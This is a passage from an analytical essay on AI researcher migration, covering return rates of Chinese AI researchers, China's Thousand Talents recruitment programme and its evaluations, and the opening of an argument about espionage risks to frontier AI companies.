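The First World War gives some idea of what researchers lose when they can no longer see the latest work. The war, and the boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies that followed, cut the two sides off from each other's research. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from their own side. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination. Productivity fell twice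 as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Home bias can't explain this, because the scientists' output fell as well as their citations to foreign work.

This loss did not require anyone to emigrate, so it is evidence about access to research in general. The nearest parallel in AI is a leading company that stops publishing, which cuts off university researchers at home as well as abroad. An emigrant inside the company can make up for only part of that lost access.

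Employees can still recommend a published paper to friends or explain a public method without revealing anything secret. This may be valuable to a team that doesn't know which of the thousands of new papers to take seriously. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 20 ideas to test, a hint that rules out ten of them cuts the average search from 21 weeks to 11. But the most useful advice often comes only from a company's unpublished experiments, and passing it on may be illegal.

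The semiconductor companies that Rosenkopf and Corredoira studied are the closest comparison here because, like frontier AI companies, they keep valuable methods secret. Knowledge still seems to have flowed back to the companies that lost staff. However, the study could detect this only through citations to the new employers' patents, which had already made some of the knowledge public. If those employers had patented nothing, the study would have missed any knowledge that former colleagues shared.

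Secrecy interferes least with knowledge that moves between a company's own offices, and much of the emigrants' influence in the Indian patents took this route. An origin country could therefore gain more from a frontier company's research office than from hundreds of emigrants who aren't allowed to discuss their work, provided the company shares its internal methods with that office. India or Canada is much more likely than China to get such an office from an American company, because American companies have strong political and commercial reasons to keep their most sensitive work out of China.

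Emigrants who have taken part in a frontier training run mostly work for companies that restrict what they may say. Those at universities can collaborate more freely with people at home, but few of them have taken part in such a run. For learning how to train a frontier model, joint papers and informal advice are probably a poor substitute for hiring someone who has done it.

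## Who returns, and what returnees change at home

Researchers who return home can work beside their new colleagues every day, which those who stay abroad can't do. The origin country's gain depends on how many return, how good they are and what they do there. The two best-known figures for how many Chinese AI researchers return seem to conflict.

### Ten percent or seventy percent

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up 100 people from MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had joined Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries. Because the sample is small, the true share who went to China could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%.

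Johnston and Zegart's study of DeepSeek, which the Hoover Institution updated in June 2026, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It covers the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers are known, 145 (53.5%) had only been at Chinese institutions. Among those who had also been abroad, 70.3% ended up in China.

| Starting group | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
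| Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2019 | Working in China in 2025 | 10% |
| DeepSeek authors who had studied or worked outside China | Ended up in China | 70.3% |

Both figures can be right because the studies sampled different people. Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers in the United States and checked where they went, while Johnston and Zegart began with people who had written papers for DeepSeek. Researchers who stay in the United States are very unlikely to write papers for DeepSeek, so that sample leaves out most of those who never returned.

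An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers spend one year in the United States and another 1,000 spend ten years there. Half of the one-year group and a tenth of the ten-year group go home, so 600 of the 2,000 return (30%). A company in Beijing then hires 4% of the returnees from each group, or 20 people who spent one year abroad and four who spent ten. All 24 returned, so a study of the company's staff would find a return rate of 100%.

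Sheehan and Zhuang's 10% figure is the return rate for people who were already in the United States in 2019, a group with a larger share of long-term residents than new arrivals have. For example, if ten researchers arrive each year to stay for two years and ten arrive to stay for twenty, half of all arrivals leave after two years. But at any moment the country has 20 researchers on two-year stays and 200 on twenty-year stays. New arrivals therefore probably go home more often than the 10% figure suggests.

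(China's 69% retention rate among NeurIPS authors can't settle the matter, since it counts graduates who never left together with those who came back.)

At the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, returnees would add little to the number of AI researchers in China. About 1,250 Chinese-educated researchers in Carnegie's 2025 sample work in the United States. If 10% of them went to China over the next six years, as that rate implies, China would gain about 125 people, or 3% of the 4,174 in the sample who already work there. Returnees can therefore matter a lot to Chinese AI only if they are unusually valuable.

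### Does a long stay make people settle?

According to the Hoover Institution, the time DeepSeek's authors had spent in the United States did not predict whether they stayed. If that were true of researchers in general, a host country couldn't expect them to become more likely to stay the longer they lived there. But only 13 of the authors had spent five years or more in the United States, and "most" of them returned. If nine of the 13 did, the true return rate for such researchers could be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

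The first edition of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found 49 DeepSeek authors who had held an American affiliation at some point, 31 of whom had spent just one year in the United States. Three of the nine who had spent at least five years there were still in the country, as were 12 of the other 40. The two shares are almost the same (33% and 30%), but nine people are so few that the underlying rate for the longer-stay group could easily be 15% or 60%.

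A larger sample of DeepSeek authors wouldn't help much. In the invented example, researchers who spent one year in America were five times as likely to go home as those who spent ten. But everyone at the Beijing company had returned, so its staff records would show no effect of length of stay.

Some of the long-stayers may not have worked for DeepSeek, because the career histories come from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that sometimes merges people with similar names. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, a post on the catalogue's user forum, describes a record that seemed to combine an author with a biomedical researcher. Zegart and Johnston list Zhenda Xie as a long-stayer with eight years at UCLA and Optica, a society for optics. But College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study*, which checked the team's backgrounds one by one, found that he was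 educated entirely in China. Zegart and Johnston also list Minghua Zhang, with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, which has long employed a climate scientist of that name.

The American institutions on the list also include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. A few AI researchers work in such places, but these entries are more likely to be cases of mistaken identity.

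Merged records would also make authors with American experience look more distinguished than they are, because anyone wrongly credited with a namesake's years in America would be credited with the namesake's citations too. The Hoover Institution reports that the 80 authors with any American affiliation average 4,108 citations, more than any other group.

The finding that more than half of the authors never left China is more reliable. Mistaking one researcher for another mostly adds foreign affiliations, so correcting these errors would raise the share. The main error that inflates the share is that OpenAlex misses master's degrees and internships abroad that produced no paper.

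### Return rates in larger samples

Most research on return covers wider groups than AI researchers. In *Catch-Up and Come Home*, Varga, Kollányi and Wachs (2026) compared the locations that software developers listed on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in ten snapshots taken between 2012 and 2026. They found 277,502 developers who had appeared in at least two countries. Of those they could follow for five years, 8.8% had returned to the country where they first appeared. The rate was 12.5% for South Korea, 6.9% for China and 4.6% for India.

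*Return Migration and Human Capital Flows* (Amanzadeh, Kermani and McQuade, 2024) found that far more skilled migrants return. It uses LinkedIn employment histories and is the research on 450 million careers that Kermani and McQuade later summarised. A third of skilled migrants returned within five years and 38% within ten. China's long-run return rate was close to the world average, and India's was well below it.

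Much of the difference comes from how the two sites record moves. A LinkedIn profile lists past jobs and degrees with dates, so it captures a one-year master's course abroad. About 10% of migrants returned within a year. GitHub shows only where people said they lived at the time of each snapshot. Someone who went abroad in 2022 and came back in 2023, between two snapshots, never appears as a migrant. Someone who goes home without updating their profile still appears to be abroad. The GitHub rate is therefore too low, as Varga and colleagues acknowledge, while the LinkedIn rate includes many short stays that may have transferred little know-how.

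Doctoral graduates more closely resemble the people who build frontier models. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked about 800,000 science and engineering doctorates from American universities to the graduates' later papers, which show where they work. Among graduates who kept publishing, about 10% had left the United States within five years, 20% within ten and 25% within fifteen. For those whose dissertations related to AI, the fifteen-year rate was between 20% and 30%.

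| Study | Who | Gone within 5 years | Gone within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varga and colleagues | Developers who moved abroad | 8.8% | – |
| Amanzadeh and colleagues | Skilled workers who moved abroad | 33% | 38% |
| Shvadron and colleagues | US doctoral graduates, Americans included | 10% | 20% |

The overall departure rate for doctoral graduates in the United States understates how many foreign graduates leave, because more than half of the graduates are American and few Americans emigrate. Shvadron and colleagues note that the share of graduates who leave within fifteen years is about half the foreign share of graduates. If everyone who left were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates in the sample would have left within fifteen years. The true share is lower because some Americans leave too, but it is probably well above 25%.

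That is hard to reconcile with the *stay rate* of around 90% that Sheehan and Zhuang give for Chinese students who came for doctorates. Chinese graduates stay more often than others, which explains part of the difference. A selection effect in the publication data may explain the rest, because foreign graduates who join an American company often stop publishing and drop out of the sample, while those who become professors in Seoul or Beijing stay in it. The surveys behind most stay rates have the opposite bias, since people who have moved abroad are harder to reach and answer less often.

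People who leave the United States don't always go home. Among recent graduates who left within five years, about half went to Asia and a third to Europe. Of those who went to East or South Asia, 40% went to China and only 3% to India. India is one of the largest sources of foreign students in America, so the 3% fits the low Indian return rates in the other two datasets.

These figures mostly describe moves made before 2025, and departures have probably risen since. The share of foreign physics graduates leaving the United States rose more between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 academic years than in any other one-year period recorded by the American Institute of Physics. The institute also cites a 2026 study in which the proportion of foreign scientists who thought they would probably stay fell by 30.8%, about twice the fall among Americans.

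### What brings people home

Economists expect migrants to return when the income gap that drew them abroad narrows. To test this, Varga and colleagues measured how far each developer's home country had caught up with the host country since the developer left:

convergence = ln(home income ÷ host income now) − ln(home income ÷ host income at departure)

If home incomes were 20% of host incomes when someone left and are 30% now, convergence is ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41.

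Migrants are more likely to return when their home country is catching up economically with the country they moved to. This estimate comes from comparing people who took the same route in different years, such as two engineers who left India for the United States in 2015 and 2019. The coefficient on convergence is 0.315, so a convergence of 0.41 raises the chance of returning in a given year by about 14%, for example from 2.5% to 2.8%. Simply comparing countries gives the opposite, misleading result, that faster convergence goes with less return. India has been catching up fast, but few Indians go home because Indian incomes are still far below American ones.

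Varga and colleagues forecast that by 2035 growth will raise India's yearly return rate to 12% above its starting level of 1.2%. With about 33,000 Indian developers abroad in the data, the increase comes to fewer than 50 extra returnees a year.

The estimate is also less robust than the researchers suggest. They assumed that each developer came from the first country on record, which is wrong for anyone who had emigrated before then. When they kept only people whose names loosely matched that country, the coefficient rose to 0.424. With the strictest match it fell to 0.018, although the smaller sample made the margin of error wide enough to include 0.315.

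National income is a crude guide to an AI researcher's prospects because a few companies pay far more than everyone else. Amanzadeh and colleagues looked at industries and employers instead. When a migrant's industry grew unusually fast at home (by one standard deviation), the return rate was 2.3% higher. When it grew unusually fast in the host country, the rate was 7.4% lower. When the migrant's own employer had unusually large job losses, the rate was 9.6% higher.

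If AI researchers behave like other skilled migrants, a slump in American AI would send more of them home than an equally large boom in China would attract. Recent arrivals would be the most likely to leave, since migrants who had been abroad for less than five years responded most to growth in both their host and home countries. Akee and Jones (2019) similarly found in American tax records that the earnings of immigrants of all kinds who went home had typically fallen over the previous two or three years.

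Researchers who want to work on the best models consider more than money. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that few places in China offered such work five or ten years ago. Now a Chinese researcher can train a frontier model without moving across the world or working in a second language. This also gives students less reason to leave, which probably affects the number of AI researchers in China more than return does.

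### Which researchers go back

Host countries tend to keep the strongest migrants, but those who return still tend to be more able than people who never left. Amanzadeh and colleagues estimated people's underlying ability from their wages, after allowing for experience and education. Among people from emerging economies who had gone to the United States, those who stayed were 16.5% more able than people who had never left home, and those who returned were 6.3% more able.

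The gap in research output is smaller. In their first five years after graduating, the doctoral graduates who stayed in the United States published 2.5% more papers than those who left, according to Shvadron and colleagues. Patents cited the stayers' papers 10.4% more often, among those with any patent citations. Staying may itself explain some of this, because people who remain have better-funded colleagues and more companies nearby to use their work.

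Averages like these are a poor guide to the extremes, and AI may be unusual. A very able researcher has the best job offers abroad but also the best chance of raising money for a company at home. Two of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample founded companies, compared with three of the 87 who stayed. The difference is suggestive, but chance alone would produce at least that many founders among the returnees about one time in twelve. Of the other eight returnees, two took leading roles at Chinese technology giants and five became professors at top universities.

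### What changes when they arrive

Amanzadeh and colleagues estimate that in emerging economies, a year of American work experience adds 59% to 204% more to a returnee's wage than a year of experience at home. They compared returnees with people who had attended the same university and held similar jobs at the same firm for similar pay. The result held among returnees who went home after layoffs at their American employer, so good offers that draw people home don't fully explain it.

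Higher pay doesn't prove that returnees make a country more capable. Some salaries in the data are estimated from job titles, and an employer may promote someone because a few years in California look impressive. Whether returnees' colleagues and students do better work matters more for national capability.

Varga and colleagues review research on how returnees affect their home countries. Fulbright scholarships usually require foreign students to go home for two years afterwards. Such rules help economists study the effects of return because these students didn't go home by choice or for lack of an American job. Kahn and MacGarvie found that scientists who returned under such requirements spread knowledge in their home countries. Fry found that African scientists who came back raised their colleagues' output. Choudhury found that local employees at multinational companies patented more when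 they reported to a manager who had returned from abroad.

The three findings are consistent across very different settings, which is reassuring, but none concerns a country near the frontier. A returning African scientist may bring methods and contacts that nobody else in the department has. A researcher returning to Beijing may join colleagues who have already trained a frontier model, so the findings probably apply better to India than to China, if returnees to India have enough compute.

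Choudhury's result may apply especially well to AI, since secrecy is less of an obstacle within a company. If Google or Anthropic sends an experienced Indian researcher to run a team in Bangalore, the researcher can legally teach the team unpublished methods. Amanzadeh and colleagues found that migrants were more likely to go home if their employer had a branch there.

Teaching works more slowly but can reach more people. If each of the five returnees who became professors in China graduates two doctoral students a year, together they train ten new researchers a year, as many as returned from Sheehan and Zhuang's sample in six years. The students gain only from what these professors teach them that another supervisor wouldn't have. At universities as strong as Tsinghua, that may be fairly little now, though it was probably a lot twenty years ago.

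### Who uses a returnee's science

A host country continues to benefit from researchers after they leave. Shvadron and colleagues compared, by country, the patent citations to papers that US-trained scientists wrote before and after emigrating. American organisations, mostly companies, made about 70% of the citations to the earlier papers and about 50% of those to the later ones. The share from the scientist's new country rose from about 2% to 10%.

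When a scientist leaves the United States, the American share of citations to their work falls by 20 percentage points, but the new country's share rises by only eight. Most of the loss, 12 points, goes to third countries. Even after the move, American organisations make five times as many of these citations as organisations in the new country.

These figures are shares, so they don't show whether a scientist's work became more or less useful overall after the move. They also average over many countries and fields. A scientist who moves to China may have quite a different effect from one who moves to Canada, since China has many more companies that can use AI research.

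The larger problem with applying this to frontier AI is that patents can cite only published work. The 50% figure is plausible for AI as long as leading Chinese companies keep publishing their methods, but it would be much less plausible if they became as secretive as OpenAI.

### Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI

The best-known AI returnee is Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. He graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), he finished in four years, about two fewer than usual. He had interned at Google and Meta, Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have gone to Stanford or MIT. His supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company.

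He returned to China in 2019 by this account (2023 according to Sheehan and Zhuang) and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than $1 billion, and many American startups build on its Kimi models. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which The Straits Times describes as ranking alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Yang brought home several years of research on language models with some of the best people in the field, and a reputation that must have helped with investors. He can't have brought home a method for building today's models, because he finished his doctorate a year before GPT-3, when nobody had trained a model on anything like the present scale. His career shows that doctoral training can contribute to another country's frontier capability years later, even after the specific techniques have gone out of date.

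China would probably have had frontier models without Yang, since DeepSeek and Alibaba also built them, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 borrowed much of its design from DeepSeek. If Yang had joined Apple, China might have one fewer leading company, and some of Moonshot's engineers would be working for its rivals. That would reduce variety and competition, but the loss would be much smaller than losing everything Moonshot has made.

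More recent returnees bring a different kind of knowledge, from inside frontier companies. Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. Both would have known unpublished methods, or at least which approaches had failed. It is hard to tell how much difference they made, because both Chinese companies were also hiring many others and spending heavily on compute.

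When a few people matter this much, the return rate is a poor guide to what a country gains. Suppose that three of the 100 researchers in the 2019 group were capable of founding a company like Moonshot, and that ten of the 100 went home at random. The chance that at least one of the three went home is only 27%. With the same return rate, China could have got none of them, or two.

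## Do government programmes bring back the researchers who matter?

A *returnee programme* is a government scheme that offers researchers abroad money or other incentives to return. If most of what a country gains from returning researchers comes from a handful of people like Yang, a programme could bring back thousands of scientists and still miss the ones who matter most. China's Thousand Talents Plan is the largest and most closely studied of these programmes. It recruited good young scientists and gave them their own laboratories, but the strongest candidates were more likely to turn it down, and most recruits worked in fields other than AI.

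### What the Thousand Talents Plan offered

*Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) lists China's recruitment schemes, starting with one that the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened in 1994. The Thousand Talents Plan, for academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55, followed in 2008. In 2010 the government added a youth branch, Young Thousand Talents, for scientists under 40. Nearly all the good evidence concerns the youth branch, because the government published the names of the scientists it selected.

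*Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme's terms. Candidates needed a doctorate and at least three years of research experience abroad. About 39% of those selected had earned their doctorates in China and gone abroad afterwards. Successful candidates received a lump sum of 500,000 yuan, about $75,000, and could apply for a research grant of 1 to 3 million yuan. In return, they had to work full-time in China.

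To get an award, researchers needed a Chinese university or institute to choose them and submit the application. Experts reviewed it, and a government office made the final decision. The host institution also affected how much the award was worth in practice. Liming Wang, a biologist who returned to Zhejiang University under the plan, called funding and administrative support a gamble that depended on the institution, according to the magazine The World of Chinese.

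Between 2011 and 2017 the youth branch received 16,190 applications and selected 3,589 people, of whom 506 didn't take up the post. Ash and colleagues put the whole plan at more than 7,600 scientists and $750 million. That sum would cover about seven or eight signing bonuses of the size that Altman said Meta had offered his staff. A $75,000 bonus can make a big difference to a postdoctoral researcher, but it would hardly tempt a senior researcher at OpenAI.

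Senior recruits usually worked in China part-time. The main plan often let them keep their American posts, which later made it a security concern in Washington, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). Zweig, Kang and Wang (2020) compared the publications and citations of full-time and part-time returnees in three national programmes, and found that around 2012–13 the strongest researchers came back only part-time. In *The Best Is yet to Come*, Zweig and colleagues describe the part-timers as "almost as good" as the best Chinese researchers still abroad.

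A part-time post can still transfer know-how, since visits and telephone calls were enough for most of the laser laboratories that Collins studied. But a frontier AI company is unlikely to let an employee spend part of each year working for a Chinese laboratory, so part-time schemes mostly reach university researchers.

In 2019 the government renamed the plan and stopped publishing the names of successful applicants. Modern Diplomacy's *Reverse Brain Drain* (2026) identifies the Qiming Program as its replacement. Without a list of recruits, outsiders can't repeat the earlier evaluations for the years when China was catching up in frontier AI.

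### Who accepted and who refused

Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published the leading evaluation in *Science* in 2023. It covers the youth branch's first four cohorts, selected between 2011 and 2013. According to Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists* (2023), the study included 339 people who accepted the offer and then did research in China for at least five years, and 73 who refused it and stayed abroad. The table gives their records at the time of the offer, mostly from *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI.

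| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Productivity among early-career, US-based researchers with Chinese surnames | top 15% | top 10% |

The people who refused the offer published about a fifth more than those who accepted, but the two groups differed far more in the jobs they held. Nearly all of those who refused already had faculty posts, whereas most of those who accepted were working in someone else's laboratory. The offer attracted people who could run a research group but hadn't been given the chance.

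This is a good result for a country trying to improve its universities, because researchers in the top 15% are well worth having and far more people accepted than refused. It is less encouraging for frontier AI, where a few exceptional people may matter more than the average. Still, a publication record at 34 only imperfectly predicts who will become exceptional; Yang, for example, also had no faculty post when he went home.

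### Why output rose after the move

Shi and colleagues compared each returnee with a scientist who had a similar education and early career but had stayed in academia abroad. After returning, the returnees published 27% more papers than these counterparts, and they also published more in high-impact journals. They were first author on slightly fewer papers, but last author on 144% more. In most of these fields, the last author is the head of the laboratory.

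Much of the gain came from money and staff. When Shi and colleagues held funding and team size constant, the recruits had 1.4 times as many last-authored papers as their counterparts, instead of 2.4 times, so about 70% of the gain disappeared. The recruits did particularly well in chemistry and the life sciences, which need expensive equipment and large teams.

This suggests that many scientists abroad could have done as well with the same support. It doesn't mean that the programme failed, because it was meant to provide grants and research teams. The 144% also overstates the change in each recruit's own output, since laboratory heads get credit for papers on which students did most of the work.

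Matching solves only part of the selection problem, because it makes the two groups similar in what their CVs show but not in ambition, family circumstances or unpublished results. A postdoctoral researcher who has just learned they won't get a faculty post can look the same on paper as one who is about to get an offer, but is more likely to go home. Counting only returnees who did research in China for at least five years may also make the programme look better, because it leaves out anyone who stopped sooner.

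Ash and colleagues got a less favourable result with a different comparison group. They matched recruits to other researchers who had Chinese surnames, overseas experience and similar publication trends over the five years before the award. The recruits' output fell for about three years while they settled in, then rose to 13.5% above what it would otherwise have been. Over six years, the loss and the gain cancelled out.

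Ash and colleagues' comparison group may have included people who went home without an award. If so, they measured the effect of the award alone, while Shi and colleagues measured the combined effect of the award and the move. Both studies found that recruits became heads of laboratories, but it is less certain whether they also produced more papers.

Compute is AI's closest equivalent to a chemist's equipment. Three million yuan, or about $460,000, pays for a lot in a chemistry laboratory but very little of a frontier training run.

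### Effects on colleagues

Estimates from different drafts of the same study differ on whether recruits made their new colleagues more or less productive. An early draft, Draca, Ash and colleagues' *Bootstrapping Science?* (2021), reported that existing staff produced about 2% less after a recruit arrived. By 2022 the estimate was a long-run gain of about 0.6 papers per colleague. The latest version, Ash, Cai and colleagues' *Bootstrapping Science?* (2024), reports about 0.1 extra papers a year and no detectable gain in citations. Because the estimate changed sign between drafts, the true effect is probably small.

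*Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* (2020), a study of Chinese mathematics departments, found a much larger loss. Staff hired before the start of the youth branch published about 15% less if their department later received recruits, and they seldom wrote papers with the recruits. This resembles the crowding out that Borjas and Doran found among American mathematicians. But the study compared five departments with recruits to only two without, so a problem at either of those two could have distorted the result.

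The most favourable estimates cover all returning scientists, with or without an award. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes research by Ru and colleagues, who tracked authors published in elite science journals. Local scientists' work improved by about 8% on a citation-based measure in the year they first collaborated with a returnee, and by about 15% three years later. One extra returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17% improvement among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee.

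The 17% increase is too large for the returnee to be the main cause. At that rate, five returnees would more than double the quality of everyone else's work. More likely, returnees choose institutions that are already improving. The result for collaborators is more believable, although returnees probably choose promising collaborators too.

### Recruiting foreigners

Bringing nationals home is easier than recruiting foreigners, because nationals often have family there and speak the language. Very few non-Chinese researchers used the youth branch of China's Thousand Talents programme, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*.

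China has since tried to make entry easier for foreigners. On 1 October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young science and technology workers, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that recruitment had had limited success, citing Carnegie's count.

That count is a poor test of the visa, though, because the researchers in it submitted their papers to NeurIPS in May 2025, before the visa existed. It shows how few foreigners China had attracted by then. Judging whether the visa helped will require a count from a later conference.

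It is easier to find individual prominent recruits than large numbers of them. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes Omar Yaghi, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and joined Tsinghua to lead an AI-driven research centre. It also includes the established computer scientists Ling Haibin and Liang Jie. The list covers only well-known people who moved, so it can't show how many others declined offers.

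### Schemes in other countries

Other governments have copied parts of this approach, but none of the schemes below appears to have an evaluation comparable to the one by Shi and colleagues.

Canada has funded AI research chairs since 2017 to recruit professors and keep those it already has. The chairs may have contributed to Canada's strong inflow of AI researchers around 2020, but Zeki's data can't separate their effect from the effects of immigration rules and the wider job market.

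The European Union launched Choose Europe for Science in May 2025, with €500 million for 2025–27, and Britain announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund the following month. It is too early to measure what either programme's recruits have achieved. The programmes can't explain much of the net movement of AI workers to Europe that Interface found, because its data end in September 2025, before many people could have moved for the new money.

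South Korea's World Class University project brought in scholars from abroad, and India pays overseas scientists to make short research visits. Neither programme has a measured effect on frontier AI. South Korea still relies mainly on researchers it educated itself. India's visiting scientists go back to their jobs abroad, which limits what they can teach about the daily work of building models.

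The Gulf states have few AI researchers abroad to bring home, so they recruit foreigners. Abu Dhabi, for example, founded a university devoted to AI in 2019 and hired many of its professors from other countries. No one has reliably estimated how much frontier capability this has added, or how much would remain if the professors left.

### How many would have come anyway

Every candidate for China's youth branch already had a Chinese institution that wanted to hire them. The government turned down about 12,600 applications. The awards changed many people's decisions only if most of the rejected candidates stayed abroad instead of taking the job anyway. Comparing candidates who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost would come close to a natural experiment, but nobody outside the government can make that comparison because it never published the names of those it rejected.

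The mathematics study, which covers 953 people hired by 24 leading Chinese departments between 2000 and 2017, offers a rough alternative. The share with a doctorate from one of the world's top 50 departments outside China rose from 5.8% before the youth branch to 16.2% afterwards, or about 59 of the 365 people hired in the later period. At the earlier rate there would have been about 21, which suggests that about a third of the 59 would have come anyway. The increase remained after adjustments for economic growth, research funding and the number of Chinese people studying abroad.

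Nearly all of the increase occurred at the most elite universities, where the share rose from about 7% to almost 30%. Elsewhere it rose from about 5% to 7%. The money seems to have mainly helped institutions that were already attractive.

The estimate of a third is probably too low, because this method counts the effects of everything else that made China more attractive after 2010 as effects of the programme. Two elite departments received no recruits from the youth branch until 2016. They hired few people with top foreign doctorates, yet their new staff arrived with more citations than those hired by the five elite departments that did receive recruits. Some Chinese departments could evidently hire stronger researchers without the awards.

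The cost of each additional returnee depends heavily on the share of recruits who would have returned anyway. Suppose an award costs 2.5 million yuan, counting the bonus and a mid-sized research grant. If a third of recruits would have returned without it, the government pays about 3.75 million yuan for each additional returnee, rising to 25 million if nine tenths would have.

More people now have reasons to return without an award. Ru and colleagues counted 31 returning scientists in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) attributes recent departures partly to American hostility and partly to larger research budgets in China. A programme that persuaded researchers to return in 2011 could, in 2026, be paying mostly for moves that would happen anyway.

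Tax breaks for returning scientists have the same problem. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, cited in the mathematics study, found that top tax rates affect where the most successful inventors live. Tax cuts can therefore attract such people, but the government also gives up revenue from everyone who was coming home anyway. If a tax break worth $50,000 a year per scientist attracts 20 people and also goes to 100 who would have returned without it, each extra scientist costs $300,000 a year.

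### Spending the money at home

Most of an award pays for research, so it isn't wasted on someone who would have returned anyway. The same money could instead fund a researcher who never left or train more students.

China was well placed to compare the two because, alongside the youth branch, it ran a similar scheme for researchers under 38 who were already in the country. That scheme had supported 2,398 people by the time of the 2019 list. No study seems to have compared what the two schemes achieved for the same money. The mathematics study mentions the option of spending at home but doesn't estimate the benefit.

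The indirect evidence is mixed on whether recruiting researchers from abroad achieves more than funding those at home. Since funding and team size explain most of the recruits' gain in last-authored papers, equally able researchers at home should also benefit from larger grants. Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov, in *The rise of China in academic research*, credit a national science plan that began in 2006 with setting off the surge in Chinese publications and citations. But Ash et al. found that a recruit's colleagues published more when the recruit had a foreign doctorate, and not when the doctorate was Chinese. Both kinds of recruit brought money, so foreign training seems to have added something that money didn't.

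In AI, China has gained more by keeping graduates than its returnee programmes could plausibly have added. If its retention rate had stayed at the 2022 level, about 700 fewer people in Carnegie's 2025 sample would be working there. Some of the 700 are returnees, but Carnegie attributes the higher retention mainly to jobs in China's AI industry and stricter American visa rules. The youth branch's recruits, by contrast, have under 5% of their publications in computer science, equivalent to about 140 people across all fields of computing.

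The best-known AI returnees also went into business. ByteDance and Tencent could offer Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu large research teams and plenty of compute, which matter more to researchers like them than a university start-up grant. China already has many people who have trained large models, so extra spending would probably do more for frontier AI there if it went to compute and domestic research jobs rather than to bringing more researchers back. India has few such people, and bringing back even a handful could be worth a high price.

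## The espionage argument and its evidence

American security officials suspected that the part-time posts in China's Thousand Talents Plan were a way to collect secrets, because senior scientists could carry work from one laboratory to the other. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, calls economic espionage a significant aspect of the plan in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025). The same worry now extends to foreign staff at AI companies, few of whom have any link to a talent programme.

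### Four premises

The best case for restricting foreign researchers doesn't assume that many of them are spies. It needs only four premises:

1. Foreign researchers in the host country gain access to valuable secrets.
2. A foreign state can induce or compel some of them to pass those secrets on.
3. What they pass on adds real capability to that state's AI developers.
4. Screening by nationality lowers the risk at an acceptable cost.

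If one person could steal a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, even a tiny chance that any given person would do so might justify an expensive precaution.

Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley made most of this argument in a letter to nine AI companies, which Senator Banks's office published as *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). They were most concerned about *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Stealing these, they wrote, is more like stealing the finished product than stealing a blueprint. They asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of them have access to the weights, and which jobs it bars them from holding. Three months earlier, according to The Washington Times (2026), Senator Tom Cotton and ten colleagues had urged the Energy Department to expel thousands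 of Chinese nationals from its laboratories, partly to protect its AI work.

The FBI has made the broader case for years. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes Christopher Wray, then FBI director, as saying in January 2022 that the bureau had over 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. The committee also quotes a warning about "non-traditional collectors", meaning engineers, business people, academics and students who do genuine work and may not realise they are helping the Chinese state.

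Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) describes a July 2026 congressional hearing where former officials applied this to AI. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. Some people who give such warnings have seen classified evidence, which is a reason to take them seriously but also means that outsiders can't check what they say.

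### Who has secrets, and who can be pressed

The first premise is true of some jobs but not many others. People who plan training runs at a frontier company know which experiments failed, and a few can copy the weights. Someone who works on the company's billing system may know nothing a rival would want. Most AI researchers at universities intend to publish what they find, so they have fewer secrets to pass on.

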